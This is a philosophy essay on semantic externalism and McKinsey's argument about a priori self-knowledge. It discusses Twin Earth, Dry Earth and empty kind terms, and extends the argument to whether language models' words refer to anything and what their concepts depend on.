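Nuccetelli, in *Knowing that One Knows What One Is Talking About*, argues that specific dependence claims rest on facts about the history of words. Externalists deny that descriptions in a speaker's mind settle what "water" applies to. They usually say that a causal chain settles it, running from samples of the stuff to the people who introduced the word and then to later speakers. Nobody can tell just by thinking whether a particular word has such a chain behind it.

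Physicists once used the term "luminiferous ether" for a substance they thought filled empty space and carried light. The term referred to nothing, and they gave it up after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 failed to detect the ether. According to Nuccetelli, two duplicates could both think that ether is lighter than phlogiston no matter how much their surroundings differed. Oscar can't know a priori that "water" doesn't also refer to nothing. So the most he can claim a priori is that if his thought involves the term "water", *and* this is a genuine natural-kind term, then there is or has been water around him. He would have to investigate to know that the term is genuine.

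This answer turns part of the problem into one about self-knowledge. If having the concept of water already requires a genuine term, the extra condition adds nothing to the original premise, and Oscar is then uncertain whether he has that concept or only seems to. Nuccetelli accepts a limit of this kind on self-knowledge by distinguishing two senses of "a priori". A belief is a priori in the strong sense if it rests on no empirical assumption. It is a priori in the weak sense if it needs no investigation in normal circumstances but rests on empirical assumptions, so that new evidence could undermine it. "I have a headache" is a priori only in the weak sense, because it assumes that I have a head. For Nuccetelli, Oscar's knowledge that he is thinking that water is wet is also a priori only in the weak sense, which is less than many defenders of armchair self-knowledge wanted.

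### Whether an empirical dependence is trivial

Some externalists hold that thoughts depend on the environment in a way that can be known only empirically. McKinsey replies that this leaves externalism with nothing distinctive to claim, since all of Oscar's thoughts depend in that way on his having had a mother. A later McKinsey paper, *Externalism and Privileged Access are Inconsistent*, adds another objection. Kripke's empirical necessities make sense because substances such as water have hidden natures for scientists to discover, but concepts are abstract, like numbers, and have none. McKinsey therefore finds it unintelligible that the concept of water could be necessarily but not logically linked to something external.

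McKinsey also holds that Dave's thought about Larry logically depends on Larry's existence, even though nobody can know this dependence a priori. We can know a priori the general principle behind it, that if one thing stands in a relation to another, the other exists. McKinsey therefore thinks some externalists give up the claim of logical dependence too soon when they reason that the dependence cannot be logical because nobody can know it a priori.

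The charge of triviality is most damaging to the condition McLaughlin and Tye proposed. Contact with hydrogen and oxygen, unlike having a mother, is related to water. But Oscar and his twin may both have had such contact, so it cannot explain why their thoughts differ, and explaining that difference was the point of Twin Earth.

It does not apply to Larkin, who denies only that we can *know* the dependence a priori and does not suggest that it is trivial. McKinsey agrees that we cannot know it a priori. But Larkin's point does not answer McKinsey's own version of the argument, which assumes only that the dependence is logical.

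Burge's either-or condition is also not trivial, since it concerns water and people who talk about water, and thinking that 2 + 2 = 4 requires neither. McKinsey points out that Burge, following Putnam, described the dependence in 1982 as logical entailment and seems to have turned to metaphysical entailment only later, when defending armchair self-knowledge. If reflection on an ignorant thinker establishes the either-or condition, Burge needs some other reason to say that Oscar cannot know it a priori.

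Ball and Nuccetelli have the best reply. Externalists can say that duplicates may differ in what they think because their surroundings differ. Duplicates can differ this way in their thoughts about water but, as far as anyone has shown, not in the thought that 2 + 2 = 4, which Oscar and his twin share. The claim is not trivial, because it contradicts the traditional view of thought. Externalists can also make it without claiming that anyone who has the concept of water must live in a world with water. Nuccetelli makes much the same point against McKinsey, arguing that claims about particular substances matter to externalists because they support this general claim about content.

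Externalists also don't need concepts to have hidden natures. We may need to investigate how a particular person came to have a concept, or which concept her word expresses, but these are facts about her and her history. For example, psychologists might have to do experiments to find out what a child needs to acquire the concept of seven, although the number seven has no hidden nature.

If we can trust thought experiments at all, Oscar can know a priori that when he uses a word to name whatever kind of stuff is around him, some external condition helps to settle which concept he expresses. This tells him very little about the world, because the condition might be the presence of water, contact with people who talk about it, or perhaps even the absence of any such liquid. If he adds the premise that he has the concept of water, he can conclude only that his surroundings and history are of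 some sort that allows a person to have it.

It is less clear whether he can know a priori that if he has thoughts at all, something besides himself exists. Nuccetelli calls this a complex question and leaves it open. Ball is not convinced even of the similar claim that nobody can have a concept of a natural kind without having interacted with *some* object. A brain in a vat might pick out a kind by a description that used only concepts of its own experiences and perhaps, if Kant was right that these are a priori, concepts such as space and cause.

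On the evidence so far, the specific claim that water exists if Oscar has the concept of water is not a priori. Burge's deluded chemists seem to have the concept even though water doesn't exist in their world. An Oscar who knows no chemistry is in a different position, but he would still need to know that "water" names a kind, which he cannot find out by reflection. He could do without that knowledge only if Boghossian is right that an empty word of this sort expresses no concept.

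## What a language model's concepts would depend on

Oscar has drunk water and swum in it, but a language model trained only on text has had no such contact. If the model has the concept of water, it must have got the concept from what people wrote, so the external condition E has to concern those people.

The dependence premise requires only that E be necessary for having the concept. But if no connection through text could be enough for having it, a text-only model would lack the concept, and the self-knowledge premise in its version of McKinsey's argument would be false. Most of the literature addresses a related question, whether the words in a model's output refer to anything.

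### How text could connect a model to water

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt an example of Putnam's. Some ants crawling in the sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same words. His message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, while the ants' trail is not about anybody. The message is also false, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Yet Luke may know of Peano only from one mistaken sentence he read, so that the one substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because of its "natural history", the chain of use that runs from Peano through other speakers to the sentence Luke read.

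Sceptics have argued that a text-only model has access only to form, the arrangement of symbols, and that form does not determine what symbols refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that form alone does not determine reference, but they point out that the words in the training text also have a history. People whose use of "water" goes back to actual water wrote that text, so a model trained on it receives a word with the same history. On the externalist view, this history can fix what the word refers to even if the user of the word has no access to it.

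Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen that displays text and lets him reply. If Izzy learned to write fluently, most people would accept that he could write about Peano. This is good evidence that text can be a sufficient channel for reference. But Izzy has a human mind, so the example does not show that a neural network limited to text would refer to anything, and Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim that it does. They think the central question is whether a model belongs to a speech community, and they leave it open.

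Deference is another possible link. Putnam's word "elm" referred to elms and not beeches because he deferred to people who could tell them apart. If deferring requires an attitude towards botanists, a model may be incapable of it. On a less demanding view, deferring requires only a disposition to bring one's use of a word into line with other people's. Pretraining does something like this, but it adjusts the network to the usage of everyone in the corpus, including people who call spiders insects, whereas Putnam deferred to experts.

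Mandelkern and Linzen report that the philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks externalism explains how a chatbot's words can refer to things, but doesn't do the same for a plain language model. A medical chatbot's task concerns actual rashes, while a plain language model only has to predict where the word "rash" will appear. A chatbot might also change how it uses a word when a user corrects it, at least for the rest of the conversation.

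Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, adapt Kripke's theory to machines. According to Kripke, somebody fixes what a name refers to, perhaps at a baptism, and other people pass the name on, each intending to use it as the previous person did. Cappelen and Dever consider an imaginary program, SmartCredit, that classifies loan applicants as high or low risk. Nothing in its history resembles a baptism, and it has no intentions. They regard baptisms and intentions as peculiarities of how humans establish reference, and propose that training does the same job for a network. Programmers give the network past cases labelled "high risk" or "low risk", score its outputs against the labels, and adjust the weights to improve the score. On their account, this process anchors the outputs to the property of being high risk.

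Small details of training could change which property the network's output represents. If a programmer called Pat adds fictional applicants to the training data, the network might instead be anchored to being someone Pat *would think* high risk. The scoring rule could matter too. Suppose an applicant really is high risk and the network lowers its estimate of that probability from 0.01 to 0.001. The Brier score, based on squared errors, rises by less than 2 per cent, while the log-loss score, based on logarithms, rises by 50 per cent. Networks trained under the two rules will therefore make different mistakes, and Cappelen and Dever think their outputs might represent slightly different properties.

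This account does not transfer easily to pretraining on text. SmartCredit's labels record facts about borrowers, but in pretraining the "label" is only the next token. Taken literally, the account would anchor a language model to facts about which words follow which. Another of Cappelen and Dever's principles fits better. It says that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. Water is presumably the dominant source of most of what people write about water.

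### Whether borrowing a word takes an intention

Suppose I hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to my pet aardvark. When I use the name for the aardvark, it does not refer to the emperor, even though I got it from people who were talking about him. Kripke used this example to show that someone who picks up a name from others must intend to use it for the same thing they do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that models cannot have this intention, even the implicit kind that children have.

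The paper gives several reasons. Tokens reflect how often strings of characters occur, so they often do not match units of meaning. The word "bat" gets the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the writer meant the animal or the sports equipment. Engineers also use the same type of network for proteins and brain scans, so nothing in the design indicates that the vectors stand for language. The paper also objects to the principle about dominant causes. Millions of people are called Muhammad, so the name may have no dominant source in the training text. If the dominant source is a famous boxer, a model that reports another Muhammad's credit score would be referring to the boxer.

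The arguments about vectors and design are weaker than they look. Later layers of the network combine the single starting vector for "bat" with information from the surrounding words, so the internal states differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Nerve cells use the same kind of electrical impulse for sight and for hearing, yet people can represent light. Networks of the same design also end up with very different weights when one is trained on English and another on proteins. None of this shows that models have the intention Kripke required, and it is unclear what would.

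Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* assumes that models have no mental states and argues that their words can refer anyway. Koch's *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* explains why models don't need the intention that Kripke required. Kripke included it to exclude people like the aardvark's owner, who are free to stop following an existing practice and start a new one. Models lack that freedom because engineers build them to continue the practices in their training text. Their design therefore keeps their use of words continuous with those practices, as intentions do for people.

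Users can easily get a model to start a new practice, though. If I tell a chatbot that my aardvark is called Napoleon, it will use that name for the aardvark. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, observe that models also seem to use newly invented names for newly created things, and those names cannot have inherited their reference from the training text. They take this as evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least for anyone who gives some credence to interpretationism, the view that a system has such states if and only if they explain its behaviour well. The behaviour that is a problem for Koch's argument therefore also gives some reason to think that models have intentions, which Koch's argument does not rely on. In the ordinary case, where nobody has given "water" an unusual meaning, Koch's argument seems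 reasonable.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that natural history cannot fix reference by itself, even for people. It can explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than XYZ, since XYZ played no part in the history of the word on Earth. But it cannot explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than oxygen, since every sample of water anyone has pointed at contained oxygen, which is therefore equally part of that history. Adding that ordinary speakers defer to chemists does not solve the problem. Chemists also use "water" for what they drink, which is not pure H2O, and even in the laboratory what they count as water varies with the experiment. An account would have to explain which of their uses everyone else defers to, and it is hard to see how it could do this without appealing to beliefs or intentions.

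Ostertag seems to be right about this, but the problem is less serious for a model than it might appear. Human writers use "water" for water and not for oxygen, whatever explains this, so a model that can inherit their usage needs no separate solution. Ostertag accepts that a model's outputs could in principle refer if models have the right intentions, or if deference is not essential to reference. Ostertag also allows that a word's history can be *part* of what makes it refer, which is all that the dependence premise needs.

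### Referring words and having a concept

Even if the word "water" in a model's output refers to water, the model may not have the concept. Lederman and Mahowald point out that a photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the machine made the copy by accident. They call this derivative reference, because it depends on what the original author wrote. New sentences can also refer in this way. If a simple program replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful, although nobody wrote it.

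A photocopy of the sentence "I have the concept of water" would also contain a word that refers to water, but photocopiers have no concepts. The self-knowledge premise therefore requires more than most of these accounts try to establish. Some philosophers would readily grant that premise. Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent.

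The premise may also not be simply true or false. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, proposes that reference consists in a "referential profile", which includes descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences and habits of accepting correction, rather than in a single link between a word and a thing. A model has no memories or perceptions of water. But people's dealings with water leave patterns in what they write, and training can turn those patterns into stable numerical relations inside a network. Rhee thinks this may give models a derivative form of reference that differs from the human kind. Rhee also reports Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière's view that internal states refer only if they carry information about the world and have a selection history that gave them the function of carrying it.

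If concepts are like Rhee's profiles, McKinsey's argument needs a rule for how much of a profile is enough to have the concept. Requiring perception would exclude every text-only model, while requiring only suitable inferences and acceptance of correction might admit many of them.

### The argument in a model's case

Assume, then, that a text-only model has the concept of water. What would E have to be?

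"Water exists" is too strong a candidate for E. Burge's deluded chemists had the concept of water in a world without water, and a model trained on their writings could presumably get it from them. E must therefore also allow for writers who had the concept without contact with water.

Even that may be too strong. If developers removed every mention of water from a corpus but left in the rest of chemistry, a capable model might still work out that hydrogen and oxygen can form such a compound, as Burge's solitary theorist did. Brown sets such cases aside by considering only agnostic thinkers. That restriction would suit a model trained only on text from before 1750, but current models are trained on a great deal of chemistry. So E should also allow for writers who supplied only the ingredients of the concept.

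The weakest version that still seems worth defending is this:

1. If I have the concept of water, then my training data descend at least partly from thinkers who had contact with water, had the concept of water in some other way, or had other concepts from which I could form it.
2. I have the concept of water.
3. So my training data descend at least partly from such thinkers.

Here "I" stands for a text-only model with frozen weights, and we assume that nothing in the prompt has taught it the concept. "Descend" should cover text that another model generated, as long as the chain eventually leads back to thinkers of the right kind. It should also cover copies. Cappelen and Dever describe a network that someone trains in Oslo on duck photographs and then emails to Austin. The copy in Austin was never trained itself, so "my training data" has to mean the data that shaped the weights, wherever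 that happened.

This condition is weak, but a model could fail it. Suppose that ants, by coincidence, traced out all the text on the internet, and engineers trained a network on a transcript. The network could end up with the same weights as an ordinary model. On a natural-history account, its word "water" would refer to nothing, because none of the text came from a speaker.

Some philosophers would still reject line 1. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names are connected to human chains of communication, but appeals to design intention to argue that its outputs can still have meaning. If a model's concepts got their content from its designers, line 1 would have to mention the designers as well as the sources of the data.

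### Models trained on images or sensor data

When a camera photographs a lake, light from the water affects the image without passing through anyone's mind. A model trained on such photographs could be connected to water even if nobody had ever written about water. For this model, line 1 needs to include the
option that water affected the recordings in the training data, in addition to the existing option that the data descend from thinkers of the kinds already listed.

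So giving a model a camera makes E weaker. E can't simply be "a camera recorded water", because an image model can acquire a concept without any such recording. In another of Cappelen and Dever's examples, programmers start with a network that recognises Pacific black ducks. They use a description of an eider's colouring to adjust the network's weights, and the new network then identifies photographs of eiders fairly reliably, although nobody trained it on one. Cappelen and Dever leave open whether its outputs are really about eiders. Developers could similarly train a network on computer-generated pictures of water, and its connection to water would then run through the people who designed the graphics.

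The human options disappear only if the developers use raw recordings, without captions, labels or simulations. E would then require water, or perhaps its ingredients, to have affected the sensors. But it would be harder to say why the model had the concept of *water*, because every photograph of a lake also shows a shiny surface, and everything the camera records as water contains oxygen. This is Ostertag's problem again, and the model now has no human labels from which to inherit a solution.

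The type of sensor also affects whether a Twin Earth argument applies. H2O and XYZ look the same, so photographs of them could match pixel for pixel, and networks trained on those photographs could be identical. A chemical sensor would give different readings on the two planets, so networks trained on its readings would differ internally. Externalism might still be true of those networks, but a Twin Earth argument couldn't support it, because that argument requires internal duplicates.

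### Whether a model could know the first line by reflection

The training text of a large model probably includes Putnam, Burge and much discussion of McKinsey. A model might therefore output line 1 only because philosophers have written things like it. If that were its whole basis for the claim, it would be relying on testimony, as I do when I believe a theorem because mathematicians tell me they have proved it.

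The source of an idea does not settle what justifies it. A student who first meets Twin Earth in a textbook can think the example through and reach her own verdict. A model that can reason could in principle do the same. This could be tested by training a model on text that excludes the philosophy of language, describing some Twin Earth cases to it, and seeing whether it arrived at the dependence claim. Its verdicts would still draw on what it had learned from its training text about how people use "water", but people's verdicts also draw on their experience of using the word.

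Some conditions on a model's concepts may be impossible to discover by reflection. Cappelen and Dever choose between theories of what an AI system represents by asking which theory would give the system's human interpreters the most knowledge. The answer can depend on who uses the system and what they use it for. They also suspect that some hard cases have no answer yet, and that the answer will depend on decisions speech communities have yet to make.

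A more basic difficulty with line 1 is that it mentions training data. If any dependence claim is a priori, reflection might show that anyone with the concept of water has had contact with water, got the concept from others, or formed it from other concepts. This applies equally to Oscar and to a model. To reach line 1, the model also has to know that it is a neural network, that it has never had a camera or any other sensor, and that it got its concepts through training. No thought experiment can establish these things. A model could learn them from documents in its training data or from its prompt, but that would be empirical evidence. From the general claim alone, it could conclude that it was connected to water, or to thinkers with suitable concepts, in one of these ways, but not that the connection ran through its training.

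## Dry Earth and concepts that refer to nothing

Boghossian's case for the dependence premise ended with the claim that if there were no water, the word "water" would express no concept. To argue for this, Boghossian imagines a planet called Dry Earth. Its rivers, lakes and taps are dry, but its people seem to see a clear, tasteless liquid in them, which they call "water". One of them, Dry Oscar, is a duplicate of Oscar. Like Oscar, and unlike Burge's deluded chemists, he knows no chemistry.

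Scientists have made similar mistakes on a smaller scale. Most eighteenth-century chemists believed that combustible things contained a substance called phlogiston, which escaped when they burned. In 1774 Joseph Priestley made a gas in which candles burned unusually brightly. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it could absorb more phlogiston than ordinary air could. The gas was oxygen. Antoine Lavoisier argued that burning things combine with it, and most chemists stopped believing in phlogiston.

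Both premises of the argument depend on whether Dry Oscar has a concept when he says "water". If he does, then there is a concept that seems, from the inside, exactly like Oscar's and does not require water. Oscar cannot tell by reflection that his own concept is a different one, so he cannot know a priori that having it requires water. If Dry Oscar has no such concept, then when he says to himself "water is wet", he seems to himself to be thinking something but is not. If people can be wrong about that, it is less clear that Oscar can know a priori that he is thinking about water.

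Priestley could also have made Boghossian's three-line argument about phlogiston: if I have the concept of phlogiston, then phlogiston exists; I have the concept; so phlogiston exists. The conclusion is false, so one of the premises must be false.

### Boghossian's dilemma

Boghossian argues that externalism does not imply that a word with no referent expresses no concept. Externalists say that a referent *individuates* a concept, which means only that a word with a different referent would have expressed a different concept. Similarly, in a village where children take their father's surname, a child with a different father would have had a different surname, but a child whose father is unknown may still have a surname. Twin Earth supports only the claim about individuation. It leaves open the possibility that "water" expresses some concept on Dry Earth, as long as this is not the concept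 it expresses on Earth or on Twin Earth.

On Dry Earth, "water" might express a compound concept, such as "the clear, tasteless liquid that flows in the taps and rivers around here". Boghossian finds this intuitively plausible, since Dry Earth's people would then mean something definite by "water" and would be wrong to think that there was any. But a Twin Earth test requires "water" to express an atomic concept on Earth, meaning one without parts. Dry Oscar uses the word exactly as Oscar does, so the same word, with the same role in reasoning, would express an atomic concept on Earth and a compound one on Dry Earth. Boghossian thinks that this cannot happen, because whether a concept has parts is a matter of its internal "syntax", which does not depend on what is in the rivers.

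If the concept is atomic instead, Boghossian asks what a liquid would have to be like for the concept to apply to it. On Earth, it has to be the same kind of liquid as the samples that people call "water." Dry Earth has no such samples, so there is no fact about which property "water" stands for there, or about what "water is wet" means. Externalists cannot accept a concept like that, because their argument from Twin Earth assumes that a concept determines what it applies to.

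Boghossian concludes that Dry Oscar's word "water" expresses no determinate concept. He thinks Twin Earth externalism, combined with its other commitments, implies that a concept cannot exist without its referent, though the view does not say so outright. If Oscar can follow this reasoning without investigating his environment, he can know a priori that water exists or has existed if "water" expresses a concept.

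### Whether a concept's structure can depend on its surroundings

*What Externalists Should Say About Dry Earth* (Korman 2006) offers two counterexamples to the principle that duplicates must have concepts with the same structure. In the first, which Derek Ball suggested, Oscar picks up the word "H2O" by ear, as "aichtuwo". He knows that it is a name for water but does not realise that its parts mean anything. If Burge is right about the arthritis patient, Oscar still has his community's concept, which is compound. Oscar's duplicate lives in a community where the experts treat "H2O" as a simple name, so his concept is atomic.

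In the second case, two duplicates each introduce a word, "F", and stipulate that it expresses the atomic concept *two* if there are aliens and the compound concept *the even prime* if there are not. If only one of them lives in a world with aliens, their words express concepts with different structures.

Both examples are about which concept a word expresses. They do less to show that the mental symbols of two duplicates could differ in structure, the possibility Boghossian finds hardest to understand. Someone who has just introduced "F" does not obviously think with either concept yet. Korman accepts that philosophers who regard concepts as symbols in a mental language would have to stop assuming that a symbol's physical features settle its structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Ludlow has accepted that syntax can depend on the environment, while conceding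 that the view is uncomfortable. Ted Parent objects that Boghossian's later arguments for the principle may beg the question, because they rely on an internalist account of logical form.

In *Empty Natural Kind Terms and Dry-Earth*, Besson finds the compound option unmotivated, even if it is coherent. It makes sense to explain "jade" by describing what its two minerals have in common, but "water" on Dry Earth refers to nothing, so there is nothing for such a description to capture.

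Phlogiston gives the compound option only limited support. Chemists introduced "phlogiston" for whatever substance played a certain part in burning, so a description was available from the start. The word could have expressed the same compound concept whether or not phlogiston existed, whereas "water" is supposed to express an atomic concept on Earth. The description would also have to be fairly detailed. Burning wood gives off carbon dioxide, so if "phlogiston" had just meant "what burning wood gives off", phlogiston would exist.

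### Atomic concepts without a natural kind

Korman prefers the atomic option. On his account, externalism is a theory of natural-kind concepts, and an empty concept is not one, because there is no kind for it to be a concept of. Externalists already allow that the concept of food applies to things with very different natures, so they can say that Dry Oscar's concept, although it has no parts, applies to any liquid with the obvious properties of water. Larkin gives the same answer in *Twin Earth, Dry Earth, and Knowing the Width of Water*. The people of Dry Earth meant to use a description only to pick out a kind of stuff, but there was no such stuff, so the description ended up determining what the word applies to.

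But Dry Oscar intends "water" to name a natural kind. In *Semantic externalism and A Priori self-knowledge* (2006), Haukioja defends a distinction between concepts that in fact denote a natural kind and concepts that aim to denote one. If "the concept of water" has to denote a kind, Oscar cannot know a priori that he has it. If it only has to aim to denote one, he may know that he has it, but having it does not guarantee that there is any water. The deduction fails either way. Boghossian's dilemma was supposed to rule out this reply by showing that externalists cannot make sense of a concept that aims to denote a kind but denotes nothing.

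Haukioja answers with two-dimensional semantics, which distinguishes two ways of asking what a word picks out in a possible world. We can consider the world *as actual*, by supposing that it is the one we live in. If our lakes turn out to contain XYZ, "water" has picked out XYZ all along. Or we can consider it *as counterfactual*, by holding the facts about our own lakes fixed and asking what the word applies to in a world that might have existed instead. Since our lakes contain H2O, XYZ in another world's lakes is not water. A word's "primary intension" is what it picks out in each world considered as actual, and its "secondary intension" is what it picks out in each world considered as counterfactual. Nimtz (2004), in *Two-Dimensionalism and Natural Kind Terms*, describes how Frank Jackson and David Chalmers have used this framework to revive a descriptive account of natural-kind words.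 To find out which concept "water" expresses on Dry Earth, Haukioja considers a dry world as actual, and holds that the question then has a determinate answer.

Korman uses a similar method but does not think that it commits anyone to two-dimensional semantics. Suppose we learned that Earth had always been dry. Then the illusion faded, and a liquid with all the properties we had attributed to water began to rain down. Korman thinks we would be right to say that there was real water at last. Other suppositions about our surroundings give other results:

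| What we suppose about our own lakes and rivers | What "water" then applies to in any possible world |
|---|---|
| They contain H2O | H2O only |
| They contain XYZ | XYZ only |
| Each contains a different liquid | Anything watery |
| They are dry, and the water is an illusion | Anything watery (some people would say nothing) |

Korman thinks these verdicts reflect what speakers tacitly intend. Oscar, Twin Oscar and Dry Oscar have matching intentions because they are duplicates, but their surroundings determine which row applies to each, so they have different concepts. An internalist could reply that what Oscar means by "water" is the whole table, which he shares with his duplicates, and two-dimensionalists treat something like it as narrow content. But externalists can say that the intentions help determine which concept a word expresses without being part of that concept, just as the village's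 rule for surnames is not part of anybody's surname.

Other externalists give the empty concept an unusual referent. Besson reports that Sanford Goldberg takes empty natural-kind terms to refer to the empty set, and that Tom Stoneham takes them to refer to the property of being identical with nothing. On Stoneham's view, "there is water in the lake" has a definite meaning on Dry Earth, but it could not be true of any possible lake. Besson objects that "water" and "phlogiston" would then refer to the same thing on Dry Earth, although they seem to mean different things. Goldberg explains the difference by the words' functional roles, meaning the parts they play in speakers' reasoning. These roles do not depend on the speakers' surroundings.

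Besson considers it a substantial concession to internalism to say that functional roles give empty words their meanings, because it is then unclear why they couldn't do the same for all words. But meaning could depend on both role and referent. Oscar's and Twin Oscar's words would then have the same role but different referents, and so different meanings, which is all that the Twin Earth argument requires.

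The philosopher Gabriel Segal raised a further difficulty, which Korman describes. Everything on Dry Earth that could give Dry Oscar his concept also exists on Earth, along with water, so Oscar ought to have that concept too. Sawyer's answer, in *Sufficient absences*, relies on the idea that the absence of water is a relevant feature of an environment, which seems reasonable. Suppose the village gives children their mother's surname when the father is unknown. A child with a known father also has a mother, but does not get her surname.

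### Segal's dilemma about unicorns

Segal's best-known objection to externalism concerns whether an empty concept could have applied to anything. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, if the concept of a unicorn is necessarily empty, unicorns are as impossible as round squares, which most people find hard to believe. If the concept could have applied to something, a description such as "horse with a horn" fixes its content. That description is the same whether or not unicorns exist, so the content doesn't depend on the surroundings and externalism is false of this concept.

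Kripke accepted that unicorns are impossible. Many possible species could fit the stories while differing in their internal structure, and nothing makes any one of them the species of unicorns. The same reasoning would apply to phlogiston, since different substances might have played its role in worlds with different chemistry.

Segal, in *Reference, Causal Powers, Externalist Intuitions and Unicorns*, disputes Kripke's account of how people used the word "unicorn". Kripke supposed that medieval people believed Sir Galahad had met a unicorn, and said they would have agreed that animals of another species that looked just like it were not unicorns. Segal replies that this is a historical claim for which Kripke gave no historical evidence. A twelfth-century bestiary describes two sorts of unicorn, one as small as a young goat and the other with a horse's body and an elephant's feet. Medieval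 readers also did not have the modern concept of a species, so they might not have understood the question. Segal thinks philosophers should be more cautious about treating their own intuitions as everyone's. He and the anthropologist Scott Atran started asking Maya people in Yucatán whether birds in a distant land that looked, moved and sounded exactly like the local chachalacas, but had different ancestors, would be chachalacas. They had not properly analysed the answers when Segal wrote the paper.

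In response to the dilemma, Korman says that externalists can decide case by case. Perhaps there could not have been unicorns, but there could have been hoverboards. If a description fixes the content of some empty concept, externalism is false of that concept, but Korman's externalists never claimed it was true of every concept. This seems to answer the dilemma. Segal's doubts about intuitions are harder to answer, because Korman's table also relies on intuitions, and Korman admits that people disagree about the row for a dry world.

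### Besson's argument that externalists have no meaning to offer

A predicate that is true of nothing is not mysterious. *Are there empty natural kind terms* (2008), a blog post that suggests "phlogiston" and "caloric" as candidates for empty natural kind terms, calls emptiness in this sense uninteresting. Besson distinguishes terms that refer to a kind with no samples from terms that fail to refer to any kind. "Dodo" arguably still refers to a kind of bird, although no dodos are left. A term that fails to refer to anything is a more serious problem for externalists, because they use the referent to help explain what the term means.

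Could "water" mean the same on Dry Earth as on Earth? Dry Earth has no closer connection to H2O than to XYZ, so "water" would also have to mean the same there as on Twin Earth. It would then mean the same on Earth and Twin Earth, which externalists deny. (Burge's chemists escape this argument because their theory connects them to H2O in particular.)

Besson next considers whether the word could refer to a kind with no samples on Dry Earth. H2O and XYZ are equally good candidates, and neither has had any effect on Dry Earth, so no causal chain connects the word to one rather than the other. A special kind called "dwater" would need a nature of its own, and nothing about Dry Earth gives it one.

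Besson rejects descriptive meanings as ad hoc and suggests that externalists should take seriously the view that empty natural-kind words are meaningless. The obvious objection is that people seem to understand these words. When Lavoisier denied that phlogiston existed, he seemed to be saying something true. An externalist could reply that he was really saying that the word "phlogiston" does not refer to anything. It is harder to explain away the arguments in which Priestley and Lavoisier worked out what the phlogiston theory predicted and compared it with experiments.

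Besson's argument also has a gap because it groups Korman's view with descriptive ones, although the concept is atomic on the version Korman prefers. In a footnote, Besson considers whether "water" on Dry Earth might refer to a single property determined by the obvious features that water and XYZ share, and accepts that there would then be only one candidate for its referent. Besson offers this option to internalists, but it is awkward for them because it makes "water" a different kind of expression on Dry Earth. It suits externalists better, since they want the word to differ in meaning between Earth and Dry Earth. Besson makes a stronger point in saying that our intuitions are less clear about Dry Earth than about Twin Earth.

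### What happens to the two premises

If Dry Oscar has no concept of the relevant sort, Oscar may be able to know the dependence premise a priori, but the self-knowledge premise becomes less secure. Boghossian assumes that armchair self-knowledge includes being able to tell whether a word expresses a concept. Dry Oscar reflects just as carefully as Oscar and gets this wrong. Oscar may still have this knowledge, since a method can give people knowledge in normal circumstances even if it would mislead them in strange ones. But Oscar's circumstances are normal in this respect only if there is water. Whether he could use the knowledge to *learn* that there is water is a question about the transmission of warrant.

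Korman thinks Dry Oscar has a different concept from Oscar's. If so, Dry Oscar is right that he has the concept he calls "water", but his dependence premise is mistaken if he thinks that having the concept requires such a liquid to exist. Oscar cannot tell by reflection that he is not making the same mistake, so he cannot know his own dependence premise a priori. He can still know by reflection what he is thinking, but not everything about his concepts. He cannot tell whether his "water" concept applies to one kind of liquid or to anything watery, and if the compound option is correct, he cannot tell whether the concept has parts. Korman thinks externalists long ago gave up the claim that reflection can reveal all of a concept's properties.

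If Dry Oscar has the same concept as Oscar, the dependence premise is false, but Besson shows that externalists cannot say this about someone who knows no chemistry.

Priestley defended phlogiston until he died in 1804. It is much more plausible that he had a concept of phlogiston and was wrong that it existed than that he argued for decades without having any thoughts about it. So the false premise in his version of the three lines is the first. "Water" on Dry Earth is not quite the same, because chemists defined phlogiston by what it was supposed to do, while Dry Oscar intends "water" to name whatever is in the glass. But he also believes that water is clear, tasteless and good to drink, and those beliefs give his word a meaning even though the glass is empty.

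## Language models trained on invented things

A text-only language model doesn't have even the illusion of seeing water, so a Dry Earth case for it has to be built from text. Suppose the people of Dry Earth, under their illusion, write about their rivers exactly as we write about ours. If two models started out alike and were trained in the same way, one on their text and one on ours, they would end up identical, as in the Twin Earth case for networks. No test of either model could then reveal which one had learned about a real liquid.

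It would be more informative to train the same model on documents about a real liquid and an invented one. Researchers could make up a liquid called orvel, generate thousands of encyclopedia entries and laboratory reports about it, and train an existing model on them. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, built a dataset of this kind about invented events. The researchers could then ask the model Twin Earth questions, such as whether a liquid that looks and tastes like orvel but has a different molecular structure is orvel. As a control, they would do the same for a real liquid that the model had never read about, using the same number of documents in the same style.

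The closest published experiments either implant false claims, mostly about real things, or test invented names without training the model on them. To interpret them, we need to separate three questions: whether a name is familiar to the model, which depends roughly on how much the training text contained about it; whether the text presents the thing as fact or labels it as fiction; and whether the thing is real. Unicorns are familiar but unreal, and most modern text treats them as mythical. A small Polish village may be unfamiliar but real. Phlogiston is unreal, but eighteenth-century chemists wrote about it as fact. Oscar and Dry Oscar differ only in whether the liquid is real, since both are familiar with the word "water" and take water to exist.

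### Recognising a name

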